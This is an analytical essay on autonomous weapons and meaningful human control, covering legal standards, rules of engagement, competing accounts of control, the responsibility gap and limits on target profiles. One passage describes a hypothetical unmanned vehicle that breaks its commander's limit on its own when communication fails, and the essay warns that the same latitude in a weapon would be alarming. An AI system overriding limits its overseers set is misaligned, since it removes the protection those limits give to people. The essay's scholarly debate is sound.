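# Human control over autonomous weapons and the rules for using lethal force

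## Autonomous weapons and the law on using force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. To engage a target means to apply force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), and a United States Department of Defense directive uses nearly the same wording. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so a weapon can meet it without looking like a robot or containing artificial intelligence.

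An autonomous weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. It strikes when a reading fits its target profile, the set of sensor features that causes it to treat something as a target. The person who switched it on knows what kind of thing it will attack, but does not pick the particular object and may not know when or where the strike will come. Most of the legal and moral argument about these weapons starts from this limit on what the person knows and decides. After a review conference in November 2026, the Turkish outlet Anews reported that governments had still not settled whether to write binding rules for these weapons, despite more than a decade of talks in Geneva.

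Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places where there are no civilians. According to the ICRC, almost all of these weapons have an operator who watches them and can step in. The ICRC worries that these practices are becoming less strict as militaries invest in swarms, AI-based targeting and weapons that search for targets.

### The steps of an engagement

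Suppose an enemy air-defence unit switches on a radar. Before a weapon can hit the radar, a sensor has to detect its signal. A person or a machine then has to identify it as a hostile radar, not a civilian one, and select it from whatever else is in range. A person has to decide that an attack is lawful and worth making, and then the weapon has to fire.

In a planned campaign, these steps become a long procedure. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces it through NATO doctrine: staff officers locate a candidate target, build a file on it, check the intelligence, review the legality of attacking it and rank it against other targets. The crew that carries out the attack must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Existing weapons take over only the last part of this process, and how much of that part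 they take over varies considerably.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Loitering munition (Harpy) | Ship-defence gun (Phalanx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors and a person watching the feed | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Machine, against a stored library of signals | Machine, by evaluating the threat |
| Select | Person | Machine, within a category a person has fixed | Machine, within limits a person has fixed |
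| Decide | Person, for this target | Person, at launch, for anything that matches | Person, on activation, with a chance to cancel |
| Fire | Person | Machine | Machine |

The drone column shows the ordinary arrangement. The aircraft has no pilot on board, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a human operator makes every decision about targets and force.

A loitering munition is a flying warhead that stays over an area until it finds a target. Some models leave the final choice to a person, but the Israeli-made Harpy attacks without further human confirmation once launched. Its operators send it into a set area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks any that matches. Sari contrasts this with the American AGM-88 missile, which also homes in on radar signals but which a crew fires at a radar they have already identified.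 The Harpy counts as autonomous because its operators choose only the category of target, not the individual radar. A homing missile released to attack any radar of a given type within a search area would start to resemble the Harpy.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships from incoming missiles. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, without operator input. According to Sari, the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that such a gun only detects objects that fit parameters its controller has set, rather than selecting targets by its own reasoning. If "selecting" required such reasoning, hardly any existing weapon would qualify as autonomous.

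Whether landmines count as autonomous weapons is disputed. The ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a mine goes off in response to its surroundings without anyone choosing the victim. Many participants in the Geneva talks exclude them. Sari agrees, because a mine applies no criteria and does not select among possible targets.

The "decide" row of the table needs careful reading because the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to attack, although people often say that the machine decides. For the Harpy, the ICRC's claim is true only in a limited sense. The person who launches it decides in advance about a whole class of future strikes, and the weapon then attacks when a radar signal matches one in its library, without anyone approving each strike.

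No weapon in the field is known to run the whole procedure from first discovery to attack. The example people cite most often is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A United Nations panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. As Sari points out, the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the munition did its own target development or legal validation.

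### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes a person's role in the weapon's cycle of action, or "loop." With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a human acts. With a person on the loop, the weapon can attack on its own while a human supervises and can intervene. With the person out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human control once activated.

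The difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is one of degree, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026). It puts the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence out of the loop because an operator may be able to intervene but cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine. The ICRC stresses that the user of the same class of ship-defence gun can cancel or suspend an attack, which would put it on the loop. Both descriptions are accurate, since the ICRC describes what the controls permit and *Warfare* describes what a person can do in the seconds available. Classifying a weapon as on or out of the loop therefore does little to show whether anyone has meaningful human control, the disputed requirement that people have enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a weapon's use of force.

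The term "semi-autonomous" is even less reliable. *Warfare* uses it for weapons with a person on the loop, while the US directive uses it for weapons that engage only targets an operator has already selected, a meaning that fits the AGM-88 more closely.

A decision-support system produces assessments, predictions or suggestions but applies no force itself. Project Maven, an American programme, picks out and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. The ICRC does not consider such a system an autonomous weapon as long as a human makes the decision. Sari agrees, because at least one layer of human decision-making separates the software from any explosion.

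Sari notes that some of these tools may reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software proposes. An analyst who approves suggestions without examining them may exercise less judgement than an officer who sends a Harpy into an area of sea containing only enemy warships, yet only the Harpy is an autonomous weapon. The distinction still matters legally because the rules on weapons apply directly to autonomous weapons.

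### Two legal standards

Two bodies of law govern when a person may use lethal force against another, and they start from different questions.

Under international humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, whether a person may be attacked depends on their status. The Canadian Office of the Judge Advocate General's *Soldier's Handbook on the Law of Armed Conflict Applicable to Land Warfare* (2025) states that soldiers may attack enemy combatants anywhere and at any time, including while those combatants are asleep. Combatants do not have to be threatening anyone, and the attacker usually does not have to warn them. The exception is combatants who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have fallen into enemy hands, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness.

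Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Moving into position for an attack generally counts as direct participation, but sympathising with the enemy or failing to report enemy activity generally does not. A soldier in doubt must treat the person as a civilian and hold fire.

Three further rules apply to every attack:

- Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A civilian lorry that the enemy has requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a lawful target during that use. The same lorry carrying a fleeing family is not.
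- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An officer who could destroy one parked army truck only by bringing down an occupied block of flats would have to leave the truck alone.
- Precautions are the feasible steps that spare civilians. If a bridge carries both military supplies and local traffic, the attacker should strike at an hour when few civilians are crossing, and should warn the population beforehand unless circumstances, such as the need for surprise, rule that out.

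The law-enforcement standard comes from human rights law and depends on what the person is doing. It allows potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) lists the conditions as absolute necessity, last resort and proportionality, and considers that autonomous weapons aimed at people would probably be incompatible with them. Proportionality here means weighing the force used against the danger the person poses, so the suspect's life counts. In war, it means weighing harm to bystanders against military gain, without counting the lives of enemy soldiers.

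The status rule roughly suits machines when the target is a warship or a tank, which a sensor could identify, but it mostly fails when the target is a person. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands and another who is bringing a rifle to his shoulder. The two movements can look alike in sensor data, but the first soldier is protected. A person's status can change within seconds, and a civilian's status depends on conduct and intent. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them for the enemy becomes a target while doing so.

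It is also not always clear which standard applies. Soldiers in an armed conflict do more than fight; they also man checkpoints, guard buildings and face demonstrators. Carswell, who examined the operative wording of military orders on force, calls the line between hostilities and law enforcement one of three crucial debates in the field.

### Rules of engagement and self-defence

Soldiers receive orders, called rules of engagement, that set out when, where, how and against whom they may use force, so they do not have to work this out from treaties. These orders must always stay within the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch (2026) stresses. They are often narrower than the law, because a government may have political or diplomatic reasons to forbid something that the law allows.

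The standing rules of engagement of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff give unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or others whom they have orders to protect, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent force against them. Both definitions also include force, used or threatened, that impedes the unit's mission. Because "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, identifying hostile intent depends heavily on the observer's judgement.

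Both triggers concern conduct. If the proper authority declares an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack its members because they belong to that force, without waiting for either trigger.

### A stranger at the gate

Soldiers are guarding the gate of a base at dusk. A man walks towards them with something long under his arm. They shout at him to stop, but he keeps coming.

During a war, humanitarian law lets guards shoot a man at once, without shouting a warning, if they recognise his uniform as the enemy army's. But if he drops what he is carrying and puts up his hands, they must not fire.

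But if he wears ordinary clothes and they cannot tell who he is, the same body of law requires them to presume that he is a civilian. A civilian does not join the fighting by ignoring a shout. He might be deaf, or carrying a length of pipe. He might also be moving into position to attack, which would already make him a lawful target, but his walk would look the same.

If the gate is in a country at peace, the law-enforcement standard applies, and whether he wears a uniform no longer determines whether the guards may shoot him. They should use whatever lesser means they have, such as calling again, shutting the gate or getting behind cover. They may shoot only if he is about to kill or seriously injure someone and nothing milder will stop him, so they may not shoot him just because he keeps walking.

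American guards acting in self-defence under their standing rules would ask whether a person has shown hostile intent. If he levels a rifle at them, he clearly has, and they may use the force they need to respond decisively. Before then, they should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, though *Rules of Engagement* says that de-escalation is not required. Because an "imminent" threat can be more than a few seconds away, they may be entitled to fire earlier than a police officer would be. Soldiers from most European countries may have to wait longer than the Americans. Gaston (2017) found that their states base self-defence on domestic law and interpret it much more narrowly, which can leave troops unable to respond to ambiguous threats.

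*Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires on any moving object within a set area. At this gate, it would fire on the man in all of these versions, including the one with the pipe. Before switching it on, the operator would need to be sure that only lawful targets could come up the road.

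## What makes human control meaningful

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, officials in his ministry had described a drone that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. They wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let such a drone fire based on its own sensor data. They thought this would be legal, provided the system assessed the rules of war properly.

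Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013). It welcomed the minister's promise, but said that the doctrine note cast doubt on it and that the government had yet to explain what human control would involve. Even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a minimal sense, because someone always sets some of the parameters of its mission. Article 36 asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over every individual attack.

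The word "meaningful" matters because a person can be part of a weapon's loop and still contribute nothing. Article 36 (2013) described to delegates in Geneva someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, without any other information. The weapon cannot fire without this person, but a timer could do the same job. Roff and Moyes (2016) started from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The first was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second was that pressing a button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not count as control in any substantive sense.

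Article 36 also had a deeper objection to the doctrine note, which treated distinction and proportionality as hard problems that a machine might one day solve. The group replied that these rules cannot be solved that way. Nobody can state in advance how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military gain, so the law relies on people who make a moral judgement and who could have chosen to break the rule. If that is right, better software would not remove the need for a person.

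### What the accounts require

In its 2013 paper, the group Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need someone to consider the target and its surroundings at the time.

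Three years later the list had grown. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* gives the newer elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The biggest change is the potential for intervention, because a weapon that nobody can recall could meet the 2013 test but would have difficulty meeting this one. Roff and Moyes also insisted that control must apply to attacks at the lowest tactical level. Otherwise, a government could call a whole week of strikes one "attack" and say a general had approved it.

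Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, proposed a less demanding standard in a 2015 primer, which does not require anyone to be watching when the weapon strikes. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful. The weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

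The roboticist Noel Sharkey approached the question by ranking ways of dividing the work between person and machine. His ladder has five levels, given here in the slightly adapted form that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini use:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
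4. Software selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set at the start, with no further human involvement.

The ladder alone does not show which level is high enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini address this by identifying three roles for the human. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone a court could hold criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

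They then match the required level of control to the weapon and its use. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, but states may agree on exceptions for particular weapons in particular settings. Level 4 might be enough for a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles. Level 3 might be enough on the high seas or in a desert, where there are no civilians, even if the targets are people. Anything that makes a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering, learning or swarming, returns the requirement to levels 1 and 2. They reject level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to an operator.

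Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the most philosophical account in 2018. They started from a theory of free will in which people control their conduct when the mechanism behind it is their own and responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so that its behaviour changes if those reasons change. The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

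Wood (2026), who writes on military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the tracking condition goes too far. He imagines that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to his office and will fall ill if the room is cold. That gives him a moral reason to turn up the heating, which his thermostat cannot detect. If he forgets to turn it up, he has failed his colleague but still controls the thermostat. Wood argues that the law has likewise never required weapons to respond to reasons.

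Wood is right about weapons taken alone. A rifle does not respond to reasons either, but the soldier holding it can lower it when an enemy surrenders. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Masoud Zamani, Lieber Institute, 2025) quotes a version of the tracking condition that counts the human operators and their interfaces as part of the system whose behaviour has to follow moral reasons. A rifle easily meets that version of the condition, but a weapon that nobody can influence after launch has to meet it on its own, which is much harder.

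### The weather lorry

A hypothetical case shows where these accounts differ. An enemy air-defence battery with lorry-mounted radars has moved into a farming valley. A commander has a loitering munition whose target profile is a lorry-sized vehicle with a raised antenna that emits radar signals. She knows from the test reports that the munition can mistake a civilian radar lorry for a military one. She checks the valley for civilian radar lorries and finds none, limits the munition to the valley and to three hours, and launches it. The munition has no data link, so she cannot call it back. Two hours later, a weather service's radar lorry drives into the valley to follow a storm. The munition destroys the lorry and kills the driver.

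| Account | Did she have meaningful control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | She made an informed decision with a tested weapon |
| Wood | Yes | She knew the weapon's limits and restricted its use to suit them |
| Article 36, 2013 | Probably not | Nobody knew why this lorry had become a target |
| Article 36, 2016 | No | Nobody could intervene in time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | The lorry was civilian, and this made no difference to the munition |
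| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | A level 5 weapon with hours to search |

Wood discusses a very similar case, in which an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers and hits a bulldozer. He compares the person who deployed it to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that a civilian might be inside. If one is, the outcome is terrible, but the soldier still controlled the grenade. Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending", because the user decides what to achieve and the weapon carries it out.

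The 2013 verdict is only "probably not" because the answer depends on when the attack began. If the launch started an attack on every radar in the valley, the commander took the required positive action and knew a good deal about the area. But no person started the attack if it began when the munition turned towards the lorry.

The strike meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because a commander understood the risk and took it, but this does not make up for failing their tracking condition. Amoroso and Tamburrini might drop their objection if the commander had confirmed that an enemy radar was in a particular field and then confined the munition to that field for five minutes.

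Suppose instead that the munition has a data link and an operator must approve the strike after watching ten seconds of video. This moves it to level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want more for a loitering weapon in a farming area, but the other critics would have much less to object to. An operator who recognised a weather lorry could refuse the strike, so the combined system could respond to the reason that mattered.

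Wood might become less comfortable, because he is wary of what he calls "will-offloading" systems, in which people defer to a machine's recommendation and stop making moral choices themselves. By his standard, an operator who approves whatever the software proposes could have less control than the commander who launched the munition with no link, even though the ladder puts the operator two levels higher. How often operators behave this way is an empirical question about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

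Under all of these accounts, even the most permissive, a weapon should not be given to someone who does not know how it fails. A careless commander who had never read the test reports would lack the information that Article 36 requires and could not make the informed decision that Horowitz and Scharre require. The strike could not be traced back to a person who understood the weapon. Wood would also deny that she had control, because he insists that the user must be competent and that merely deploying a weapon is not enough.

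### Who answers for the driver's death

Much of the demand for control comes from a worry that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004 for learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. The argument is that people can fairly be blamed for an outcome only if they could control or foresee it, and a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee. The machine itself cannot be blamed, since punishing it would mean nothing. There will therefore be some deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow added that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

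The problem also arises in criminal law, because a war crime normally requires intent or knowledge. The commander in the valley did not intend to kill a meteorologist or know that one was there. The programmers could say they had documented the flaw, and the officials who reviewed the weapon could say that no test covers every situation. They all contributed to the death, but perhaps none did enough to be convicted.

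In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that a hierarchy of people and decisions always leads up to the deployment of a weapon, so a chain of responsibility is always present. This is a good answer to the claim that no human decisions lie behind the weapon, but it does not settle the matter, because knowing who made each decision does not show that any of those decisions was culpable.

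A better reply is based on the decision to deploy. A commander who sends a weapon into a place where she cannot tell how it will behave has already done something wrong, whatever the weapon then does. This closes the responsibility gap when the commander is careless, but not when she is careful. The remaining gap may be less unusual than it seems, because war already produces deaths for which no individual deserves punishment. A human pilot who honestly mistook the weather lorry for a radar would not be a war criminal either.

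The remaining responsibility gap is narrower than the one Matthias and Sparrow described. It covers cases where a weapon does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, and where even a careful commander could not have foreseen it. Such cases become more likely as weapons become more opaque and their surroundings more crowded. The commander's defence also becomes stronger, since she can truthfully say that nobody could have known.

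States remain responsible for the conduct of their armed forces and could pay compensation without anyone having to prove that a particular officer was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this but do not think it replaces criminal trials, because compensation repairs a loss without declaring that someone did wrong, as a conviction does. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) offers the option of holding the people involved collectively responsible. That suits a weapon that hundreds of people helped to build and deploy, but it would still leave the driver's family without a person to put on trial.

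### Is the phrase too vague?

People on every side complain that "meaningful human control" has no fixed meaning. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) acknowledged that others had taken up his organisation's phrase and used it in different ways. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, noticed that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it is unclear whether people are supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack.

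Zamani finds the confusion in the original paper, where Article 36 first called for meaningful control as a standard for how armed forces carry out attacks, then used the same words to define a class of weapons that nobody should develop. Human Rights Watch (2016) used the phrase in the second way, describing fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. If the phrase is part of the definition, saying that fully autonomous weapons lack meaningful control is true but uninformative.

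In a later analysis, Article 36 called the phrase "meaningful human control" a "placeholder" for the recognition that some capacity for human control is needed. Its vagueness probably helped it spread. Diplomats who could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was could still discuss how much control people should have over weapons in general, and governments with opposing aims could use the same words.

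Vagueness alone should not disqualify a legal standard. Lawyers have applied the rule of proportionality for decades without putting a number on "excessive" harm, but they agree on what they are weighing. There is no such agreement about meaningful human control. In the case of the weather lorry, people who say the control was meaningful mostly mean control over the weapon, while those who disagree mean control over the strike. Defining "meaningful" more precisely would not help until they agreed on what has to be controlled.

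### The comparison with artillery

Wood mainly objects that some versions of the standard are effectively bans. If a person has to be involved in every attack, then ship-defence guns and the systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets become impermissible, since many of them have to fire faster than anyone could approve. Older weapons would also be hard to justify. A gunner firing long-range artillery cannot see who is standing where the shell will land, and a soldier who lays an anti-tank mine cannot control when it explodes. Nobody thinks that these weapons are out of control, so Wood concludes that human control does not have to be exercised at the moment of attack.

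This is a strong argument against anyone who requires constant supervision, but Article 36 did not clearly require it in 2013. It noted the usual defence of weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which is that operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the weapons are active. It objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits. Roff has since written that meaningful human control was never an argument for direct physical control, and that it concerns the processes and rules that people create. By that account, she and Wood disagree less than his charge suggests, although some campaigners do openly want a ban.

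The munition also differs from the shell. A gunner chooses a place, and the shell arrives soon afterwards. The commander in the valley chose a kind of object and a period of three hours, so where the munition exploded depended on who drove in. Her knowledge of the valley was two hours old when the driver died. Some loitering munitions can search for up to nine hours.

Wood accepts part of this, saying that precautions must become more extensive as the distance and time between release and impact grow. But he also says that a man who fires blindly into the air still controls his rifle, though not where the bullets land, and is using it criminally. That is a reasonable way to talk about rifles, but as a standard for permitting weapons it would rule out very little, because it would count almost any reckless attack as controlled. His argument is much stronger when it relies on competence and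 on limits on area and time.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that Article 36's three elements add little. She argues that attackers already have a legal duty to gather information, that requiring a person to authorise each attack loses the speed armed forces want from autonomy, and that accountability comes after the event and does not alter what the weapon does. Her second point is correct, but Article 36 was willing to accept the loss of speed. Her third seems to overlook that a commander who expects an inquiry is likely to read the test reports.

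### Control before the launch

Trabucco's own proposal begins with an imagined strike. An AI-enabled Reaper drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that they will reach houses in fifteen seconds, and asks its operator for permission to attack. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left. The drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants. Public debate then turns to whether the operator had meaningful control, which Trabucco considers the wrong question. The important decisions came long before the operator saw the alert, when someone designed the drone so that it could fire without an answer and a campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas.

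Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as judgement that people exercise at three stages, rather than the usual picture of one person's act at one moment. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and the layout of the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and set its area of operation, permitted targets and time limit. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control of the three.

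Governments that adopted this approach would have to specify who makes which judgement and when, and could no longer give a general assurance that a human is in control. Lawyers would join the design team early, because a decision about training data can determine whether a weapon is able to distinguish civilians. An inquiry into the weather lorry would ask why the target profile could not separate civilian radars from military ones, whether the tests included any civilian radars, and how the test reports described the risk, which are better questions than whether the commander should have pressed the button.

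Control spread over many people can become too weak to be meaningful. The engineer who wrote the target profile had never heard of the valley, and the commander, who had, did not know about the storm. Combining their judgements does not produce a judgement about the driver. Trabucco herself does not claim that all the stages together amount to meaningful control.

Article 36 and its allies had already accepted that control begins early. Roff and Moyes wanted mechanisms before, during and after the use of a weapon, and Roff later described these as three nested levels in a retrospective for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The remaining disagreement is whether good decisions at the early stages can replace a decision about the particular attack. They probably can for a ship-defence gun in open water, because nearly everything that matters is known in advance, whereas much of it is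 not known in advance in a farming valley.

### Command and mindfulness

The diplomats in Geneva have switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Wood regards as a new label for the same idea. Some scholars want a larger change.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command". They think control, as most people understand it, implies a supervisor who watches a machine and can always step in. An enemy will try to jam the communications link this requires, and waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed. Their model is mission command, which dates back to the Prussian army. A commander explains what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves subordinates to work out how. The machine would take the place of the subordinate. Accountability would rest more on the controls and norms of the whole military unit and less on one person's ability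 to override the machine.

Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier survives. Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as mission command working properly, because the vehicle broke a specific limit to serve the commander's broader purpose.

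That result is attractive for an ambulance but alarming for a weapon. If the munition's three hours ran out while the enemy radar was still operating and the link was down, a machine with the same latitude might keep searching, because the commander's purpose was to destroy the radar. The time limit would then no longer protect anyone who entered the valley after it expired.

Devitt had used the term earlier, in 2023, for an approach that would give the machine less freedom. She compared the commander's instructions to the directives that patients write about their future medical care. People would decide in advance which well-bounded actions a system may take in a range of situations, so that it could act without constant intervention.

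In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) proposes "mindful human control" because he thinks "meaningful" is vague and too passive. An armed force could meet the "meaningful" standard by installing a kill switch and writing down a chain of command, without anyone ever thinking about a target. Mindful control would require the user to be present, conscious, undistracted, and aware of their own tiredness and bias. A weapon's interface might not accept an approval until the user had confirmed through other sources that no civilians were near the target. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user had been paying attention and whether they had trusted the software uncritically. Holland Michel notes that Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has made a similar case for "meaningful human deliberation".

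Holland Michel's term, mindfulness, gives a clear answer in the case that started the argument in 2013, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. It is less helpful in the case of the weather lorry, where the commander was attentive when she launched the munition but nobody was paying attention to it two hours later. If mindfulness has to last until the strike, his proposal rules out every weapon that flies without a communications link, including some that defend ships. If mindfulness is required only at launch, it is hard to distinguish from the informed and conscious decision that Horowitz and Scharre asked for in 2015.

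## Limits set before a weapon is activated

A commander who does not choose each target can still limit what the weapon can encounter. If it attacks only warships, in a stretch of open sea, for one hour, almost anything it hits will be something she would have chosen to hit herself.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the methods armed forces already use to control autonomous weapons into three kinds. Some restrict the weapon, for example what it may attack and for how long. Others restrict its surroundings, usually by keeping civilians out. The rest rely on a person who supervises the weapon while it runs. Some of the experts consulted for the report thought that better technology would reduce the need for such controls, while others thought that the law would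 always require them, but both groups accepted all three kinds as a minimum.

Boulanin and colleagues held that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. From that moment, anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, even if no sensor has detected it yet. The ICRC takes the same view. In the weather lorry case, this would mean that the attack began at launch and that the commander had to judge every possible strike before launch.

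The person who activates the weapon must be satisfied that any strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops. The law requires her to consider only the effects she can anticipate. Singapore's delegate made this point in Geneva in 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But the person activating the weapon can judge whether every possible strike would be lawful only if the limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

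### What the weapon may attack

Each feature that designers add to a target profile excludes some things that resemble the target. A profile that matches any large, warm vehicle would include buses. Also requiring a military radar signal would exclude them, but the weapon would then miss some real targets, such as a radar lorry with its radar switched off. Designers can also add a no-strike list of mapped places, such as hospitals and schools, though this works less well for ambulances because they move.

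A target profile, however narrow, cannot settle whether an object is a lawful target if that depends on how people are using it. Under humanitarian law, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature. A hill may qualify because of its location, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are sleeping there. When the troops leave, the hotel no longer qualifies on that basis, but it looks the same to a sensor.

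The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which are easier to tell apart from civilian ones. For example, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect a type of enemy submarine. Earlier drafts of the text being negotiated in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contained this restriction. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks governments to put it back.

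The weather lorry example shows that this restriction is not enough by itself. The commander in the valley was hunting military radars, which are military by nature, but her weapon still killed a civilian because its profile was too loose. Restricting the type of target ensures that her intended targets will remain lawful, but only a good profile ensures that the weapon hits them.

The ICRC's other main proposal is a ban on targeting people. It would cover any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people in some other way. One reason is that civilians are difficult to recognise, but so are fighters who are surrendering or wounded. States disagree on what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it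 as surrender. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious or wave his arms in pain. An army that released a swarm of weapons unable to recognise such people might leave no survivors, and the law has long forbidden fighting on the basis that there will be none.

The proposed wording resembles the definition in the 1997 landmine treaty, which banned mines that a person sets off but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC also wants states to act before these weapons spread, as they did in 1995 when they prohibited blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle. The ICRC (2026) explains in an advocacy paper that it wants to stop only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its ban would rule out the sentry gun that fires on anyone who approaches a gate. It would allow the Phalanx, and probably the Harpy too, if its users accepted the other limits.

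The ban is easiest to defend where civilians live. In an empty desert, the argument has to rest on soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and on the ethical objection to letting a machine select people to kill. The ban also would not protect people inside a targeted object, such as the crew of a tank. Boulanin and colleagues noted that similar ethical concerns could extend to people in or near the objects a weapon attacks.

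### Where, for how long and how often

A small area contains fewer things that the weapon could mistake for a target, and the commander can check it more thoroughly. A short operating time keeps her information current. The two limits work together, since a weapon that can roam for hours will reach places that nobody has checked. Some users avoid this problem by fixing the weapon in place or steering it by remote control.

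The ICRC has not proposed a maximum area or duration, and it told delegates in 2026 that the draft text did not set one either. This is sensible, because a minute over a market could endanger more people than an hour over open water. But without a maximum, a commander could comply with a duty to set a time limit by setting a very long one, unless someone checks her reasons.

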